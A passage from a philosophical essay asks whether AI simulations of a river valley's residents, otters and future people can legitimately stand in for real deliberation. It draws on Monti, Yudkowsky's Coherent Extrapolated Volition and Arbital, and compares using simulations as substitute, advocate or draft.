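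Monti concludes that such models are not *communicative agents*, meaning speakers who try to reach an understanding with others and can take responsibility for what they say. In the 2026 paper he calls them "linguistic machines". A farmer cannot convince a chatbot of anything, even if it writes that he has, though it may convince him. Monti thinks developers could narrow this gap, but not close it, by making models better at explaining their outputs.

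This need not matter if the model is only used to predict what others would say. "The fisher would refuse" is a factual claim, and a council member who presents it can answer for it. Monti allows people to act as "moral proxies" for what a model has written, provided that they disclose where it came from and are ready to respond when others challenge it. He thinks disclosure is especially urgent in formal political procedures, whose legitimacy depends on citizens being joint authors of the law.

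It does matter if the council counts a simulated yes as an acceptance. The fisher has accepted nothing, and if Monti is right, the model cannot accept anything either. But a more capable machine would not solve the problem, because the yes would still come from someone or something other than the fisher. The same would be true of an actress who had known the fisher all her life and could improvise the fisher's part perfectly, even though she is certainly a communicative agent.

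Monti's conclusion is a stronger objection to a model that acts as an advocate. An advocate for later generations has to judge what would be good for them and take responsibility for her judgment. If a model cannot do that, a person has to adopt its arguments and defend them as her own.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that people design a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than they are, to find out what humankind would want under idealised conditions and act on that. The conditions are that "we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

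Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a friend who knows this can say that Fred really wants box B. The AI would apply the same reasoning to everything people care about, including how they would influence one another. It would act where their predicted wishes agreed and leave options open where it could not predict them. A strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused wish of 60%, so this is not a majority vote. But nobody would have the veto that each participant has in a conversation that needs everyone's acceptance.

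Yudkowsky writes that in ordinary life, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering for other people's good. He thinks an AI calls for different precautions. On this reasoning, Fred's refusal counts because his friend may be mistaken, so it would count for less as predictions improved. A fisher who demands an answer from the farmers would not accept this reasoning, since she is not complaining about a mistake.

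Yudkowsky also says that the result would have "no moral authority", and that people who disagreed would have no duty to change their minds. The fisher could therefore keep her own view of the minimum flow while the AI enforced it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, gives the proposal a firmer moral basis by connecting it with a theory on which the right thing to do is what an idealised version of oneself would want. Each person's idealised verdict then makes an action right for that person, and nobody needs to have the conversation.

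The designers would still have to decide whose wishes to include. Arbital would include all living humans, even young children and people who have never heard of AI, but not animals or the dead. One reason it gives is that animals and the dead cannot protest or withdraw their support. That gives the designers a reason not to fear them, but under the conversation test it is why the otters need an advocate. Arbital's better argument is that the AI would protect animals anyway if well-informed people would care about them. The otters would then depend on human sympathy, as they do in Kitcher's conversation.

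Yudkowsky admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He refuses to write a list of rights into the system because he expects he would get some of them wrong, but he accepts that without one, 80% of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20%. As a safeguard, he considers a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it.

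### Could simulated people be affected parties?

Predicting a fisher's answer very accurately might require a model so detailed that it could think and suffer. The council would then have created another person, told her that she might lose her living, and switched her off after she answered. Any norm that permitted such simulations would affect her, so a conversation about that norm would have to include her. Her acceptance of the river rule would also be her own, not the fisher's.

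Yudkowsky hopes to avoid this by predicting people without simulating them in such detail. He concedes that this may limit how accurately anyone can predict an individual, but thinks it may still be possible to predict humanity as a whole. For instance, the AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to some proposal. That could be enough for his purposes, but the conversation test requires everyone's acceptance, so the council has to know whether this particular fisher would refuse. The test therefore creates more pressure to simulate people in detail than his proposal does.

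He also worries that banning simulations of conscious beings could bias the results, particularly about which simulations are conscious. The valley could reduce the danger by using rougher predictions, but it would then lose the accuracy assumed throughout this argument.

### When people reject the result

Suppose the council announces that everyone would accept six units, and a fisher says she does not. As with the wise judge's forecast, her refusal may show that the simulation was wrong, or only that she is frightened, badly informed or offended that a machine has answered for her.

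Arbital illustrates the dilemma by imagining that the ancient Greeks had built an AI to act on their idealised wishes. If they could inspect the result first and reject it, they might turn down a good one because it contained no glorious deaths in battle. Without that power, they would have no protection against a disastrous fault in the design.

In the valley, the council can at least look for the cause of the disagreement. The transcript shows which argument persuaded the simulated fisher, so a farmer can make the same argument to the real one, without threats and with the relevant facts. If she changes her mind, the prediction has some support. If she gives a reason that isn't in the transcript, the simulation probably missed something. The case is hardest to judge if she repeats a reason that the simulated fisher gave up. The council may believe that she would change her mind with more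 sympathy or more time, but if it explains every refusal this way, no answer from her could count against the simulation.

The council could also use the simulation to test whether everyone would accept a rule that lets it settle disputes by simulation. Yudkowsky considers a similar case in which an AI learns to predict people and then predicts that they would not want a machine to predict them. He thinks the attempt should then fail harmlessly. If the fishers would reject government by simulation even under ideal conditions, an accurate simulation would show this, and the council could not consistently use the simulation's other results as a reason to leave the fishers out.

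### The best case for simulation

Simulation is most attractive for parties who cannot join a real conversation, such as the people who will live beside a river in 300 years. A model could compare thousands of possible futures and explain what each would mean for them, which is more than a human advocate could do alone. But it is also hard to say what accuracy would mean for such parties. Otters would never say anything about a rule, so there is no answer for the simulation to predict. For people not yet born, there may be an answer, but it depends on who is born, and it will come too late to correct the model.

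The council could also use a model to find objections that nobody has raised. It could simulate the seasonal workers with many different upbringings, to see whether the real workers have learned to expect too little. An objection found this way can be good even if the simulation is a poor likeness of the workers, and the council can ask them what they think of it.

Finally, some decisions cannot wait for a conversation. If high water reaches the valley at night and the sluice keeper has ten minutes to choose which fields to flood, he cannot consult 520 people. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems use quicker methods to estimate what the parties would agree to when time or computing power is short. It acknowledges that the ideal agreement is usually impossible to work out in complicated cases. Without a simulation, the keeper would have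 to guess, and a good simulation might well be fairer than his guess to people he does not know. The residents can still meet afterwards and perhaps change the instructions for the next flood.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and proposes designing AI systems in general to follow standards that people with different values could agree on. It holds that those standards get their authority from fair and impartial agreement. An AI system might save people a great deal of negotiation by working out what such an agreement implies in cases they had not discussed. This is easier to defend if the people have actually agreed to something the system can start from.

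### Substitute, advocate or draft

The council could use its simulation in three ways. It could replace the conversation with the simulation and adopt whatever the simulated participants accept. It could use the simulation to supply arguments on behalf of parties who cannot speak. Or it could use the simulation to draft a proposal that the people affected can accept, amend or refuse.

| | What the council does with the result | Who can correct a mistake | What a mistake is likely to cost |
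|---|---|---|---|
| **Substitute** | Adopts it | Nobody affected, before the rule takes effect | People may have to live under a rule they could not accept |
| **Advocate** | Considers it along with what real people say | Other participants, mainly on matters of fact | A party that cannot object may lose out |
| **Draft** | Puts it to the people affected | The people it misrepresents, if they read it and feel free to object | Some time, if they object |

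*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares a simulation with a real public deliberation in South Korea about two nuclear reactors, and concludes that simulated participants should not stand in for the public in policy decisions. Feofanov similarly denies that the answers of voters' "digital doubles" can legitimately express what the voters want. An accurate simulation could overcome the first objection if the only problem is that present simulations are unreliable. Feofanov's objection would still apply, because legitimacy depends on what the voters themselves have done.

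A simulated advocate has less power, since other participants can question its claims, but a person must still answer for it. It is a poor choice for a fisher who lives a mile from the hall and can speak for herself. If she is ill on the day of the meeting, she might ask a model to present her case, and she could correct any mistakes when she recovered. Because the otters could not correct a model's mistakes, the valley's residents might use several models from different developers and let a biologist challenge all of them.

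The draft requires the least accuracy from the simulation. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a worker would accept compensation, she can cross out the clause and explain that she wants to keep coming to the valley. She can also demand an answer and help make the rule, which she could not do if the simulation replaced the conversation. The draft might improve the conversation, because the residents could start from a proposal that already meets most of their objections.

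But people can approve a draft without considering it. If the council treats silence as acceptance, a fisher who is too busy or too frightened to reply has in effect been replaced by her simulation. A polished text may also influence what people think they want. Monti argues that chatbots gradually change the language in which people interpret their own needs. A fisher who reads that she values "income security" may start to argue about money and forget that she was worried about her children leaving. The council could ask people to describe their concerns before they see the draft, require an explicit yes, and make no changes to the river until everyone who can answer has agreed. This would be slow, and one stubborn farmer could hold up the rule for everyone. The council would then have to decide whether he had a reason that the others could not answer, and asking the simulation whether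 he would have agreed would not settle that.
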